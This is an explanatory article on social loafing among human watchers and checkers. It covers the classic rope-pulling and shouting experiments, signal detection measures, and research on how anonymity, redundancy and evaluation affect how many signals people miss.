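# Social loafing on vigilance, signal-detection and error-finding tasks

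## What is social loafing, and how is watching for rare signals measured?

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put in less effort when their work goes into a shared result than when it stands alone. Psychologists first measured it on physical tasks such as pulling a rope, clapping and shouting, and have since done enough experiments for a meta-analysis. It also matters when an organisation assigns two people to the same check, such as two radiologists reading the same mammogram, two nurses calculating the same drug dose, or two ship's officers monitoring the autopilot. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, points out that the second person may add less than expected if working in a team makes each of them try less hard.

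Unlike someone pulling a rope, a watcher may do nothing visible for an hour, whether they are doing the job well or badly.

### Lost effort and lost coordination

The oldest data on social loafing come from a rope-pulling experiment in the early days of work psychology. A researcher named Ringelmann asked workers to pull as hard as they could, alone or with one, two or seven others, and measured the force with a strain gauge. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) retell his results in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. A single worker averaged 63 kg, three together pulled 160 kg, and eight together pulled 248 kg, which is 49% of the combined force of eight workers pulling alone.

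That shortfall has two possible sources. People in a group may try less hard, which is social loafing, or they may try just as hard but waste some force by pulling at slightly different moments and in slightly different directions. The psychologist Ivan Steiner showed that poor coordination could account for Ringelmann's figures, because the loss grew in proportion to the number of links between members where coordination could fail.

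Latané and colleagues studied the same question using noise, which is easier to produce and measure. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone and in groups of two, four and six. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their members' solo sound pressure, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. This matches Ringelmann's pattern and has the same ambiguity, because sound waves can cancel each other and people do not peak at the same instant.

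To separate the two losses, an experimenter needs people who believe they are working in a group but are actually working alone. Psychologists call this a pseudo-group. Since these people have no one to coordinate with, any drop in output is a drop in effort. Alan Ingham and colleagues used this method in a 1974 rope-pulling study, with blindfolded volunteers and helpers who only pretended to pull. The volunteers pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85% when they believed they had more. But anyone not pulling stood and watched, so volunteers had the largest audience when they pulled alone. They may have pulled harder alone because of that audience, without slackening at all in the groups.

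The second shouting experiment fixed this flaw and kept the audience the same throughout. Thirty-six male students, six at a time, wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that no one could hear himself or the others. Before each trial, a voice on the tape announced who was to shout. On some trials the experimenters switched one man's headphones to a separate track, which told him that one other person or the whole group would shout with him, while the other five heard that he would shout alone.

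Real pairs reached 66% of their capacity and real groups of six reached 36%. In the pseudo-groups, the men shouted at 82% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was shouting, and at 74% when they believed five others were. Reduced effort therefore explains 18 of the 34 points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six. Latané and colleagues attribute half the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination, which is about right for pairs but slightly overstates the share due to effort in groups of six. Effort fell by 18 points with the first companion and by only 8 more with the next four, which is probably the more worrying result for anyone considering adding a second checker.

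One possible reason the paper gives for people easing off concerns credit and blame. If a group of *n* people earns a reward in proportion to its total output and splits it evenly, each member gets back only 1/*n* of what his own extra effort brings in. In a group of six, the incentive therefore shrinks to a sixth. Effort fell by only a quarter, so other motives must have kept the men shouting. The authors also suspected that because each man shouted both alone and in company, he may have saved his voice for the trials on which his own score would show. If so, the figures partly reflect the mixing of the two kinds of trial. The men may also have believed that the others would slack anyway, or privately decided that a certain amount of noise was enough.

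The argument about credit leads to a distinction between collective and coactive work that later experimenters rely on. In collective work, the members' results are combined into one total, such as a single reading from a sound meter. In coactive work, people do the same task side by side, but their results are kept separate. Two guards who watch two screens and keep one shared log are working collectively. If each guard keeps his own log, they are working coactively, even though they are still in the same room watching the same screens. Comparing collective with coactive work therefore separates the effect of pooling results from the effect of other people's presence, which comparing collective with solitary work cannot do.

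### The watch and its decline

Research on watching for rare signals began during the Second World War, when British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay were missing the small radar blips made by German submarines. The airmen were trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how the Royal Air Force took the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who built a laboratory version of the task.

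Mackworth's Clock Test is still the standard example of a vigilance task, a long watch for signals that are rare and easy to overlook. A pointer moves round a blank dial, one step every second, and the watcher has to report when it skips a step. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred steps. Anyone can see a skip, but it is hard to keep noticing them after an hour.

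Mackworth's watchers detected about 10% fewer signals after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* estimates that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Detection rates vary considerably between laboratories. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce three early curves for similar displays. In one, detection falls from roughly 85% of signals to 75%, and in the other two it starts around 70% and ends a little above half.

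A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. A telephone message halfway through, urging them to try harder, also produced a sharp improvement. But Shalev reports that warning them to expect more signals in a supposed danger zone had no effect. The telephone result hints that the watchers could still have done better than they were doing, though the ringing of the phone, rather than the message, may have caused the improvement.

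Shalev compares the clock task with looking for spelling mistakes, which is simple in one sentence and hard in a long text. The comparison is useful but loose, because a reader can set the pace and reread a line, while someone watching the clock can't go back to a movement they missed. In both tasks, though, the targets are rare, and Cymek notes that people are more likely to overlook a kind of target they seldom see. Cymek cites a rate of three to five cancers per thousand cases in breast screening.

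### Hits, misses and what lies behind them

At each step of the pointer, there is either a signal or no signal, and the watcher either reports a signal or stays silent. This gives four possible outcomes. Reporting a signal that occurred is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal when there was none is a false alarm, and staying silent when there was none is a correct rejection.

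Signal detection theory traces these outcomes to two properties of the watcher, sensitivity and criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes the theory as a framework for any judgement from noisy evidence. The theory assumes that every event produces some amount of evidence in the watcher's mind that a signal is there. Signals produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell-shaped curves, one for signals and one for noise, overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal.

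Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate a case in which the signal and noise peaks lie two standard deviations apart and the criterion sits half a standard deviation above the noise peak. The watcher then reports 93% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of the other events. If the criterion moves up by one standard deviation, the watcher reports 69% of signals and the false alarm rate falls to 7%. Sensitivity stays the same, but the watcher now needs stronger evidence before reporting a signal.

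Both quantities follow from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and *c* is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two peaks. A higher *c* means a stricter watcher. The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide.

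The table uses invented figures for 1,000 events that contain 10 signals, the same rate as on Mackworth's clock. The first row shows a watcher at the start of a shift, and each of the other three shows how the same watcher might perform an hour later.

| Watcher | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 20 | 970 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
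| Later: tells signal from noise less well | 5 | 5 | 112 | 878 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Later: wants more evidence | 5 | 5 | 2 | 988 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Later: looks away for three-eighths of the time | 5 | 5 | 12 | 978 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The number of signals found falls from eight to five in all three later rows, so a supervisor who counts only those can't tell the rows apart. False alarms distinguish them, rising steeply when sensitivity drops and almost vanishing when the criterion tightens. The inattentive watcher in the last row has the same sensitivity and criterion as before whenever he looks, yet the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn about mistaking inattention for these changes. The problem matters for loafing because looking away is perhaps the most natural way to loaf at a screen.

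Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because it can rise while the watcher misses more signals. At the start of the shift, the watcher is right on 978 of 1,000 events and misses two signals. After starting to want more evidence, the same watcher is right on 993 but misses five. Someone who reported nothing would be right on 990, because only 10 of the events are signals.

The remedy for missed signals depends on whether people's criterion or their sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, and that the remedies for this would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

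Real data are often harder to interpret than the table, because many watchers raise no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but a count of zero cannot fall. Suppose the watcher in the example goes from eight hits to five with no false alarms in either stretch. Researchers cannot calculate *d′* from a false-alarm rate of zero, so they commonly substitute half a false alarm. Sensitivity then appears to drop from 4.1 to 3.3, even if the watcher only became more cautious.

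Psychologists have argued for sixty years over which of these changes produces the decline. Reviews in the 1970s mostly blamed the criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the large majority of them. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss came from the zero-false-alarm problem. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in names of creatures without four legs, which drew a good number of false alarms. When they compared the targets with only these near misses, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Later work with a different method found evidence of lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses in the same data. When researchers used that method on a larger data set, the results still showed lapses but no longer showed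 lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate, who review the dispute, think it wrong to rule out lost sensitivity altogether, and that seems the safest reading.

Loafing can affect these measures only if they depend on effort, and there are signs that at least some of them do. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that flagging motivation leads people to adopt a stricter criterion. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute task of spotting zeros among forward and backward Ds. Every student had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and about half of them saw their accuracy for the block during the pause. *d′* fell by 0.17 per block without this score and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, so exhaustion alone can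 hardly explain the decline, and how much effort people chose to make probably played a part. However, one letter in six was a target, which is much more frequent than one in a hundred.

### Why finding errors is unlike pulling a rope

Rope-pulling is what Steiner calls an additive task. The group's result is the sum of its members' efforts, so any force one member holds back reduces the total. In a detection task, one member's hit is enough for the group. If one of two proofreaders catches a wrong date, the pair has caught it, and a second catch improves nothing. One member's hit can therefore cover another's miss, and how often it does depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. This means that some slacking may not hurt the pair's result. But it also gives each member a better excuse to slack, because their effort on any given error may turn out to have been unnecessary.

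The other difference is that a strain gauge registers a weak pull at once, whereas a missed signal looks exactly like a correct rejection, because the watcher stays silent in both cases. In the third row of the table, the watcher was silent 993 times, and the record doesn't show which five of those silences were misses. An experimenter can identify the misses in the laboratory, having planted the signals. In most real checking, nobody knows where the errors are, so a page with few corrections may have had few errors, a reader who marked only clear errors, or one who skimmed it. Cymek therefore measured effort separately from the number of targets found, by recording how long people inspected an image and how much of it they covered. When reports are signed, a false alarm can be traced to the person who raised it, and someone has to spend time on it. A checker who wants to avoid trouble thus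 has some reason to keep quiet when in doubt, and the resulting misses may never be discovered.

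## When do people watching in a group miss more signals?

In 1982 Stephen Harkins, one of the psychologists behind the shouting experiments, and his colleague Richard Petty extended the study of loafing to watching tasks. In their experiment, people who watched a screen as part of a group made more errors only when nobody could tell whose responses were whose and other people were also watching the same part of the screen. Harkins spent much of the next two decades studying one possible explanation, that people slack when nobody can judge how well they are doing.

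### Four people and four quadrants

Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, describes an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which participants looked for signals on a television screen with four quadrants. Half of them believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant, which made their work redundant. The other half believed that they had a different quadrant from everyone else, so nobody would catch what they missed. Harkins and Petty also told participants either that their responses would be identifiable, meaning traceable to them, or that their responses would be anonymous.

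That makes four combinations. In all four, each participant watched one quadrant of the screen. People differed only in what they believed about the others and about who would know how they had done. Poor teamwork can't explain the result, because watching your own quadrant takes no coordination.

Errors rose only among people whose responses were both anonymous and redundant, a narrower finding than the usual summary that people slack in groups. People kept watching if they had a quadrant to themselves, even though their responses were anonymous, or if they shared one with three others but their responses could be traced to them.

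Shepperd gives neither the means nor the number of participants, so his account shows the pattern but not its size. The word "only" also needs some caution, because if the task was so easy that anyone making a fair effort found nearly everything, a small drop in effort would not have changed the error count. People in the other three combinations may therefore have eased off a little too.

Another experiment in the same 1982 paper found a similar effect with a different task. Participants listed as many uses as they could for either a knife, which has many, or a detached doorknob, which has few. They worked either alone or as anonymous members of a group of nine. Anonymity reduced the number of uses people listed for the knife but not for the doorknob. Harkins and Petty had reasoned that people with a hard task would expect the others to come up with different ideas, and so would feel that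 the group needed theirs. Shepperd thinks Harkins and Petty convincingly answered the objection that a doorknob has so few uses that nobody could list many, however hard they tried.

### Misses, false alarms and totals

Shepperd defines the loss in the quadrant experiment as the number of errors on the signal detection task, without separating misses from false alarms. The watchers who slacked may therefore have overlooked more signals, reported more signals that weren't there, or both.

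This matters because total errors can fall while misses rise. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, the watcher who starts looking away misses three more signals but raises eight fewer false alarms, so his work would seem to have improved if we counted only total errors.

Comparing the number of signals a person reports with the number that appeared is even riskier. A miss lowers the person's count by one and a false alarm raises it by one, so the two errors cancel out. The table shows three invented watchers who each face 20 signals.

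| Watcher | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Signals reported | Difference from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Erratic | 6 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 0 |

The careful watcher and the cautious watcher have the same total, although the cautious one misses twice as many signals. The erratic watcher reports the right number of signals but misses six and reports six that did not occur.

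Even so, Harkins and Petty's result most likely means that the anonymous, redundant watchers missed more signals. Many people on a watch raise no false alarms, so all their errors are misses. Looking away also tends to reduce false alarms, so if that is how people loafed, the extra errors must have been misses. People who cared less may instead have begun reporting signals carelessly, which could happen if they pressed the button to look busy, but that seems a less natural way to save effort.

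Harkins knew the distinction between sensitivity and criterion. His curriculum vitae (Harkins, 2016) lists a 1975 paper with Geen on how extraverts and introverts differ in both during vigilance. Applying the same analysis to loafing would show whether people who loaf are less able to tell signals from noise or only want more evidence before reporting a signal.

Some evidence suggests that social conditions affect false alarms in particular. In *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, Claypoole and Szalma (2018) gave 132 observers a 24-minute vigilance task and compared working alone with working in the mere presence of another person and with being evaluated by someone present. The evaluating presence significantly reduced the proportion of false alarms. Mere presence brought no significant improvement, but this difference in significance doesn't prove that the two kinds of presence have different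 effects. The observers' work wasn't pooled, so the study doesn't test loafing. However, its result shows how a total error count could mislead, because fewer false alarms would lower the count even if observers found no more signals.

### Being identifiable and being judged

Harkins and Petty varied whether anyone could trace a response to the person who made it. People may care about being identified only because someone who knows which work is theirs can also judge it.

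Shepperd recounts an early shouting experiment by Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981). It used blindfolds and headsets as before, and again people shouted less when they believed they had company. The experimenters then gave everyone an individual microphone and explained that this let them tell how loudly each person shouted on every trial. After that, people shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone or in company. The microphones made each person's shouts both identifiable and comparable with other people's.

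Harkins and Jackson (1985) separated identifiability from comparison by asking people to list uses for an object. They told some participants that their lists would be identifiable and others that their lists would go into a common pool. To vary whether participants thought their lists could be compared, they told half that everyone had the same object and half that each person had a different one. Everyone actually had a knife. Identifiable participants worked harder than anonymous ones only if they believed that everyone had the same object, even though the experimenter would know which list was theirs in either case.

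Seitchik and Harkins (2014), in *The effects of nonconscious and conscious goals on performance*, define evaluation as judging the quality or quantity of a person's output. The judge, who can be someone else or the person who did the work, needs a measure of that output and a criterion to compare it with. The criterion can be social, such as how earlier participants did, or objective, such as the score for solving every problem. Evaluation potential exists when at least one of these judges has both the measure and the criterion.

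For someone watching a screen, a criterion for judging performance is usually harder to supply than a measure of output. With a signed log, everyone can see who reported twelve signals, but twelve is excellent if there were thirteen signals and poor if there were thirty. An experimenter knows the total and can decide whether to tell the watcher.

### Keeping one's own score

If people work harder because they will be judged at all, and not only because others will judge them, they should also work harder when only they will know how they did. Szymanski and Harkins (1987) tested this, again with lists of uses. Some participants believed the experimenter could evaluate their performance, and others believed he could not. Half the participants also expected to learn the average number of uses people had listed the previous term, which would let them judge themselves.

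Shepperd reports that participants produced more when they thought the experimenter could evaluate them. Participants also produced more when they expected to learn the average, even if they believed their own contributions were anonymous. Fear of being caught can't explain this, because nobody else would have known how they compared.

The next year, Harkins and Szymanski applied the idea to vigilance again in *Social loafing and self-evaluation with an objective standard* (1988). They used an objective standard, the number of signals shown during a session, instead of a social one, the average of earlier participants. To judge themselves by it, watchers had to make the extra effort of keeping track of the signals. Harkins (2000), in *The potency of the potential for experimenter and self-evaluation in motivating vigilance performance*, recalls that the chance to judge themselves was enough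 to make people do this. They also performed as well as the people whom the experimenter could evaluate.

This result is stronger than that of the 1987 experiment on listing uses, because the self-evaluators had to keep count in order to judge themselves. In the 1987 experiment, people only had to expect that someone would tell them an average. Here, a watcher who lost count could not have judged his own performance, and nobody else would have known. Harkins takes the result as a sign of how much people want to know how they have done.

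Counting might also have helped by making the task less dull. Almost nothing happens on the screen, and a running tally gives watchers something to remember and to update when a signal comes. If only the self-evaluators kept a tally, it may have kept them alert whether or not they cared how well they did. This explanation fails if everybody kept one, because the tally would have helped them all equally.

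A count is also an imperfect way to judge oneself. If the three watchers in the table compared the number of signals they had reported with the true 20, the erratic one would conclude that he had done perfectly, even though he had missed six. He might then keep missing that many without realizing it. This flaw needn't weaken the motive, since people only have to believe during the session that they will be able to judge themselves.

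### A standard for the whole group

In the experiments so far, someone could judge an individual's work. People who pool their work can also ask how well their group did. Participants in the earlier loafing studies couldn't find out because, even if they knew their group would produce a total, nobody told them what a good total was.

In both experiments reported in *Social loafing and group evaluation* (1989), Harkins and Szymanski eliminated loafing by giving the group a standard for evaluating its own performance. One experiment used an optimizing task, in which people try to get as close as they can to a correct result, and the other used a maximizing task, in which they try to produce as much as they can. Watching for signals is an optimizing task, because a perfect watcher reports every signal and nothing else, while listing uses for an object is a maximizing one. Shepperd counts the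 paper among the studies of visual vigilance, so its optimizing task presumably involved watching for signals.

The result is surprising because a group standard doesn't reveal what any one member did. Suppose four people keep watch together and learn afterwards that they found 17 of 20 signals. A member who dozed through the session gets the same score as the others, and they can't tell that he dozed. If people loaf because no one can judge their individual output, we would expect him to keep dozing.

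One explanation for his effort is that people care how their group does, provided they can find out. Shepperd interprets several studies this way, including one by Kipling Williams (1981) at a secretarial school. Williams told students that he would either evaluate their typing speed individually or combine it with that of three others. Students who believed the other three were randomly chosen typed more slowly than students typing for themselves, while those who believed they were with three friends of their own choosing tended to type faster. A group standard might give strangers some of the friends' reason to care about the group's result.

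The standard may also have made people feel needed. Shepperd raises this possibility about his own experiment with Wright (1989). People listing uses for an object slacked when their lists were pooled anonymously, but not if the group could escape a tedious memory task by reaching a target. Shepperd meant the escape as a reward, but he concedes that participants may also have thought the group would miss the target without them. Any standard could have the same effect, because a group without one can't fail, so its members have no reason to think that their own slacking would make it fail.

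### Twice as many signals

In 1988 self-evaluation had worked as well as evaluation by the experimenter, but later research on goals suggested that it was weaker. White, Kjelgaard and Harkins found in 1995 that people the experimenter asked to reach a demanding target did better than people asked to do their best, but only if the experimenter could evaluate them. Harkins, White and Utman (2000) followed up on this in *The Role of Internal and External Sources of Evaluation in Motivating Task Performance*, and found that when the target was demanding, people whose work only they could evaluate did worse than people whose work the experimenter could evaluate.

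Harkins then returned to the vigilance task and doubled the number of signals, so that people who wanted to judge their own performance had to work harder to do so. This time they performed worse than people whom the experimenter could evaluate. Harkins concludes that people are less willing to exert themselves when only they will judge the result than when someone else will, at least on tasks as simple as these.

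If people under both kinds of evaluation had twice as many signals, a harder watch can't by itself explain why one group did worse, but the extra work of keeping count might. Some self-evaluators may have stopped counting because it no longer seemed worth the trouble, which would have left them with no criterion for judging their performance and little reason to try. This is close to what Harkins has in mind. Others may have kept counting and missed signals because counting took up attention that the watch needed. Checking the accuracy of people's counts would help to distinguish these explanations, because someone who had given up would have a poor count or none.

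The dates also affect how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The 2000 paper presents the doubling experiment as a follow-up to recent research on goals, but Harkins's curriculum vitae lists a May 1990 talk with Szymanski about doubling signal density and its effect on self-evaluation. If that was the same experiment, its result came before the goal research, and Harkins fitted the explanation to data he already had. In that case, the explanation may still be right, but it hasn't been tested on a new prediction about vigilance.

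The comparison also doesn't show how much self-evaluation still helped. People who evaluated themselves did worse than those the experimenter monitored, but they could have done either much better or no better than people whom no one could judge.

### Two reasons to ease off

Harkins's evaluation account is one of two explanations for these results. The other is that people slack when they think their effort is dispensable, meaning that the group will get its result without them. Shepperd treats this as a form of free riding, which is enjoying a shared result while leaving the work to others. People who slack for this reason are thinking about the group's result, while those who slack because nobody can judge them are thinking about the consequences for themselves.

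The best-known evidence for dispensability comes from a 1983 study in which Norbert Kerr and Bruun had people blow air in pairs. Each participant believed that he was either more or less able than his partner. Some pairs were told that the better member's score would count for both (a disjunctive task), and others that the worse member's would (a conjunctive task). Participants tried harder when they thought their own effort would decide the pair's score. The supposedly abler members did so when the better score counted, and the supposedly less able when the worse score counted.

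A shared watch resembles a disjunctive task, because one member's hit is enough. Kerr and Bruun's result suggests that the person who thinks he is the weaker watcher will be the one who slacks. The parallel isn't exact, because in a disjunctive blowing task the weaker partner's breath adds nothing to the group's score, whereas a weaker watcher can still catch a signal that the better one misses. The group needs him less than it needs his partner, but he still helps unless the better watcher finds everything.

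The quadrant experiment gives the best comparison of the explanations because it varied both whether anyone could trace a person's responses and whether others watched the same area. The table shows the results expected if only one of these factors mattered.

| Responses | Quadrant | If only evaluation mattered | If only dispensability mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Own | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors |
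| Identifiable | Shared | Few errors | More errors | Few errors |
| Anonymous | Own | More errors | Few errors | Few errors |
| Anonymous | Shared | More errors | More errors | More errors |

Neither explanation alone fits all four rows. Evaluation doesn't explain why anonymous people with their own quadrants kept watching, since they had no judge to fear. Identifiable people who shared a quadrant also kept watching, even though they could have left the work to three others, and dispensability doesn't explain that. The simplest explanation that fits all four rows is that people have both motives and either one is enough to keep them going on an easy task.

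Shepperd's general framework can accommodate this. He borrows from expectancy theory, according to which people work for an outcome if they value it and think that their effort affects it. For a watcher, one can write the idea as a sum of two products:

motive to watch = (value of a good evaluation × effect of effort on the evaluation) + (value of the group's result × effect of effort on that result)

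Anonymity brings the first product close to zero, because nobody can credit or blame the watcher. Redundancy shrinks the second, because three other people will probably find the signal anyway. Only a watcher who faces both anonymity and redundancy has little reason to look. Someone who can judge his own performance has another product to add, which is why the people who could evaluate themselves in the 1988 study worked hard even when they were anonymous.

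A serious objection to counting the quadrant result in favour of dispensability is that participants may have realised their misses could be traced to them. Harkins and Petty told these participants that their responses were anonymous, but if only one person watches the upper left quadrant, any signal missed there must be that person's miss. If participants worked this out, the third row of the table would belong with the first, and evaluation alone would explain the whole experiment.

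The 1985 experiment on listing uses for an object adds to the doubt. People who believed that everyone had a different object were also the only ones covering their part of the work, yet being identifiable no longer made them try harder. If feeling needed were enough, they should all have worked hard, as the people with their own quadrants did. Perhaps people see an unwatched quadrant as a gap in the group's work but don't see a short list of uses for their own object that way. This difference between detection and brainstorming is plausible, but the two experiments were not designed to test it.

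Shepperd's broader criticism is that, as of 1993, no study had varied how much a person's effort matters to the outcome while keeping the value of contributing constant. Giving someone their own quadrant makes them necessary, but it may also make the job feel more important or interesting. He proposes holding the value constant and varying only the likelihood that a person's effort will bring the group its result.

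The later vigilance experiments are mostly easier to interpret. The 1988 result supports evaluation as the explanation, because learning how many signals there were doesn't make a watcher any more necessary to the group. The doubling experiment also supports it, because it compared two sources of evaluation. The 1989 result is ambiguous, since a group standard could work either by letting members judge their group or by making them think the group needs their help.

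If dispensability matters, people's beliefs about their partners should matter too. In a 1983 experiment by Kerr, people pumping air towards a set target slacked when a capable partner worked hard, which is consistent with free riding. They also slacked when a capable partner was visibly idle, apparently because they didn't want to carry him. In Williams and Karau (1991), by contrast, people worked harder to make up for a weak or unwilling partner, provided they cared about the result. People on a watch have less basis for either reaction, since an attentive colleague and a daydreaming one look much the same when no signal comes. A watcher probably has to rely on his assumptions about others in general.

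### When counters did better with a partner

*Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure* (Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues, 1985) reports seven studies for the US Office of Naval Research, drawing on a panel of 100 undergraduates who were paid to attend weekly sessions. Some of the studies found loafing and others didn't. Loafing didn't vary with the difficulty of the task or, in the one study that examined it, with how redundant people thought their effort was. Both results conflict with Harkins and Petty's, which is a reason not to treat redundancy as a settled cause. But a single negative finding on redundancy could also mean that the students didn't take in what the experimenters told them about the others' work.

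One of the seven studies used something close to a detection task. Students sat in pairs and wore headphones that played series of six to twelve tones, two per second, in the left ear, the right ear or both. A tone in both ears seemed to come from the middle. On some trials, one student counted the middle tones and those on one side while the other took off the headphones. On other trials, both counted. After each series, they held up fingers to show how many tones of each kind they had heard.

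Working with a partner made the students more accurate. Their counts were off by an average of 0.43 tones per series when they worked alone and by 0.32, about a quarter less, when both were counting. Barefoot and colleagues measured error as the difference between the student's count and the true number, so a missed tone and an imaginary one in the same series cancelled out. The students may therefore have missed as many tones with a partner as they did alone and made up for them by counting more imaginary ones, though it isn't clear why a partner would have that effect.

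A likelier reason for the lack of loafing is that the students were never really anonymous. Each answered with their own fingers, so anyone recording the answers could see whose count was whose. According to the evaluation account, people whose individual answers can be identified have no reason to slack. The solo trials may also have been uncomfortable because the partner sat idle while the other student counted.

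The result reversed when the students had a private task and a shared one at the same time. One student counted the left tones, the other counted the right tones, and both counted the middle ones. They made more errors on the shared tones than on their own. Barefoot and colleagues suggest that people with limited attention give it to their own work first. If they are right, a watcher can neglect the shared part of a job without trying less hard overall.

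## How large is the effect, and does it grow over a long session?

Results in the wider literature on loafing are as uneven as those in the seven studies by Barefoot and colleagues. In their meta-analysis, *Social Loafing*, Karau and Williams (1993) combined 163 comparisons between people whose work went into a group result and people whose work was counted individually, whether they worked alone or alongside others. On average, people in groups made moderately less effort, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the conditions of the work. There is much less evidence on long sessions. In the main experiment on these, students worked for 20 hours without sleep and began loafing only once they were tired.

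### The average loss

Karau and Williams measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. This is a different measure from the *d′* of signal detection theory. The mean effect was 0.44, but it fell to 0.24 when they excluded outliers, the comparisons whose results were furthest from the rest.

The last column of the table converts each average into the chance that a randomly chosen person whose work stands alone would outdo a randomly chosen person in a group. That chance would be 50% if nobody loafed. The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed and equally spread in both conditions.

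| Comparisons | *d* | Chance that the person working alone does better |
|---|---|---|
| All 163 | 0.44 | 62% |
| Outliers removed | 0.24 | 57% |
| Each member's contribution is unique | 0.03 | 51% |
| Contributions are fully redundant | 0.44 | 62% |
| The group has a standard to judge itself by | 0.03 | 51% |
| The group has no standard | 0.48 | 63% |
| Published in journals | 0.50 | 64% |
| Unpublished | 0.05 | 51% |

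How many missed signals these effects represent depends on how much watchers differ from each other. Klinger (1969), in *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance*, had students watch a flashing light for 50 minutes and report the 20 flashes that were brighter than the rest. Twelve students who first did this alone, with no feedback, missed an average of 5.2 signals, with a standard deviation of 3.2. In this task, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations would mean about 1.4 more misses per person, and an effect of 0.24 about 0.8 more. A supervisor would struggle to notice either increase in one person's record, but across a large staff, total misses would rise by 15% to 27%.

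This calculation assumes that people loaf as much on vigilance tasks as on other tasks. Karau and Williams found no difference between types of effort, and 29 of their comparisons involved perceptual tasks, so there is no obvious reason to expect less loafing when people watch a screen than when they pull a rope. But 29 comparisons could easily fail to reveal a modest difference. The average also combines different scoring methods, and a total error count can hide a change in misses.

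The average loss is almost zero when members make unique contributions or when there is a group standard. This agrees with the quadrant experiment and with Harkins and Szymanski's work on group evaluation, but the support is not fully independent, because a meta-analysis of this literature would normally include those experiments. The comparisons also come from different studies, and those that give each member a unique job may differ from the others in task or instructions.

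### What a watcher expects from effort

Karau and Williams explain these patterns with their Collective Effort Model, which builds on expectancy theory, as Shepperd's framework does. It sets out the chain of results through which people expect their effort on a shared task to lead to something they value. For two people watching the same screen, the chain runs as follows:

1. Effort improves the individual result. If I look harder, I will notice more signals.
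2. The individual result improves the group result. If I notice more signals, the two of us will report more.
3. The group result leads to an outcome for the group, such as praise, a bonus or an accident avoided.
4. I get a share of that outcome, and I care about it.

Someone working alone doesn't need the second link, between individual and group results, because the individual result is the whole result. A watcher who trusts his partner may think his own result hardly affects the group's, even if he has no doubt about the other links.

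Suppose an observer would notice 80 of 100 signals if he tried hard and 50 if he made little effort. Working alone, he gains 30 signals by trying hard. Now suppose he believes that his partner catches 80 of every 100 signals and that they miss signals independently of each other. His 30 extra finds then matter only when the partner misses, a fifth of the time, so he expects trying hard to gain the pair 6 signals. If he believes the partner catches 95 of 100, the expected gain is 1.5. He expects much less benefit from trying hard with a partner, although watching is just as tiring.

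This calculation depends only on his belief about the partner, and he has little chance to correct that belief. The partner may be reasoning the same way about him.

The effects of evaluation also fit the model. If someone judges each watcher separately, a good individual result leads directly to a valued outcome, so the second link matters less. A group standard restores the third link by giving the pair a reason to feel proud or ashamed of its total.

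The model's weakness is that "something they value" can cover almost anything, including money, pride and the wish not to let a colleague down. After an experiment, a researcher can usually find a link that was strong or weak enough to explain the result. The model is most useful when researchers use it to predict results before an experiment, for example that watchers will slacken more the better they think their partner is at the task. Experimenters could easily test this by inventing a partner and his past detection rate.

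### How far to trust the average

The most worrying result in the meta-analysis is that the average effect was 0.50 in journals but 0.05 in unpublished work. Journals tend to prefer positive results, and researchers may not bother to submit null ones. If that explains the gap, the overall mean is too high, perhaps by a lot. The unpublished studies may also have been weaker, with participants who didn't believe they were working in a group. We can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

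One study by Barefoot and colleagues, which repeated the early noise experiments with pairs of students, shows how selection could work. Students shouted about 15% less loudly when they thought their partner was shouting too, but they clapped equally loudly in both conditions. A journal article on the shouting alone would have looked like a clean replication. In the same project, paying students according to their performance made no difference to loafing, which is hard to reconcile with a model based on valued outcomes.

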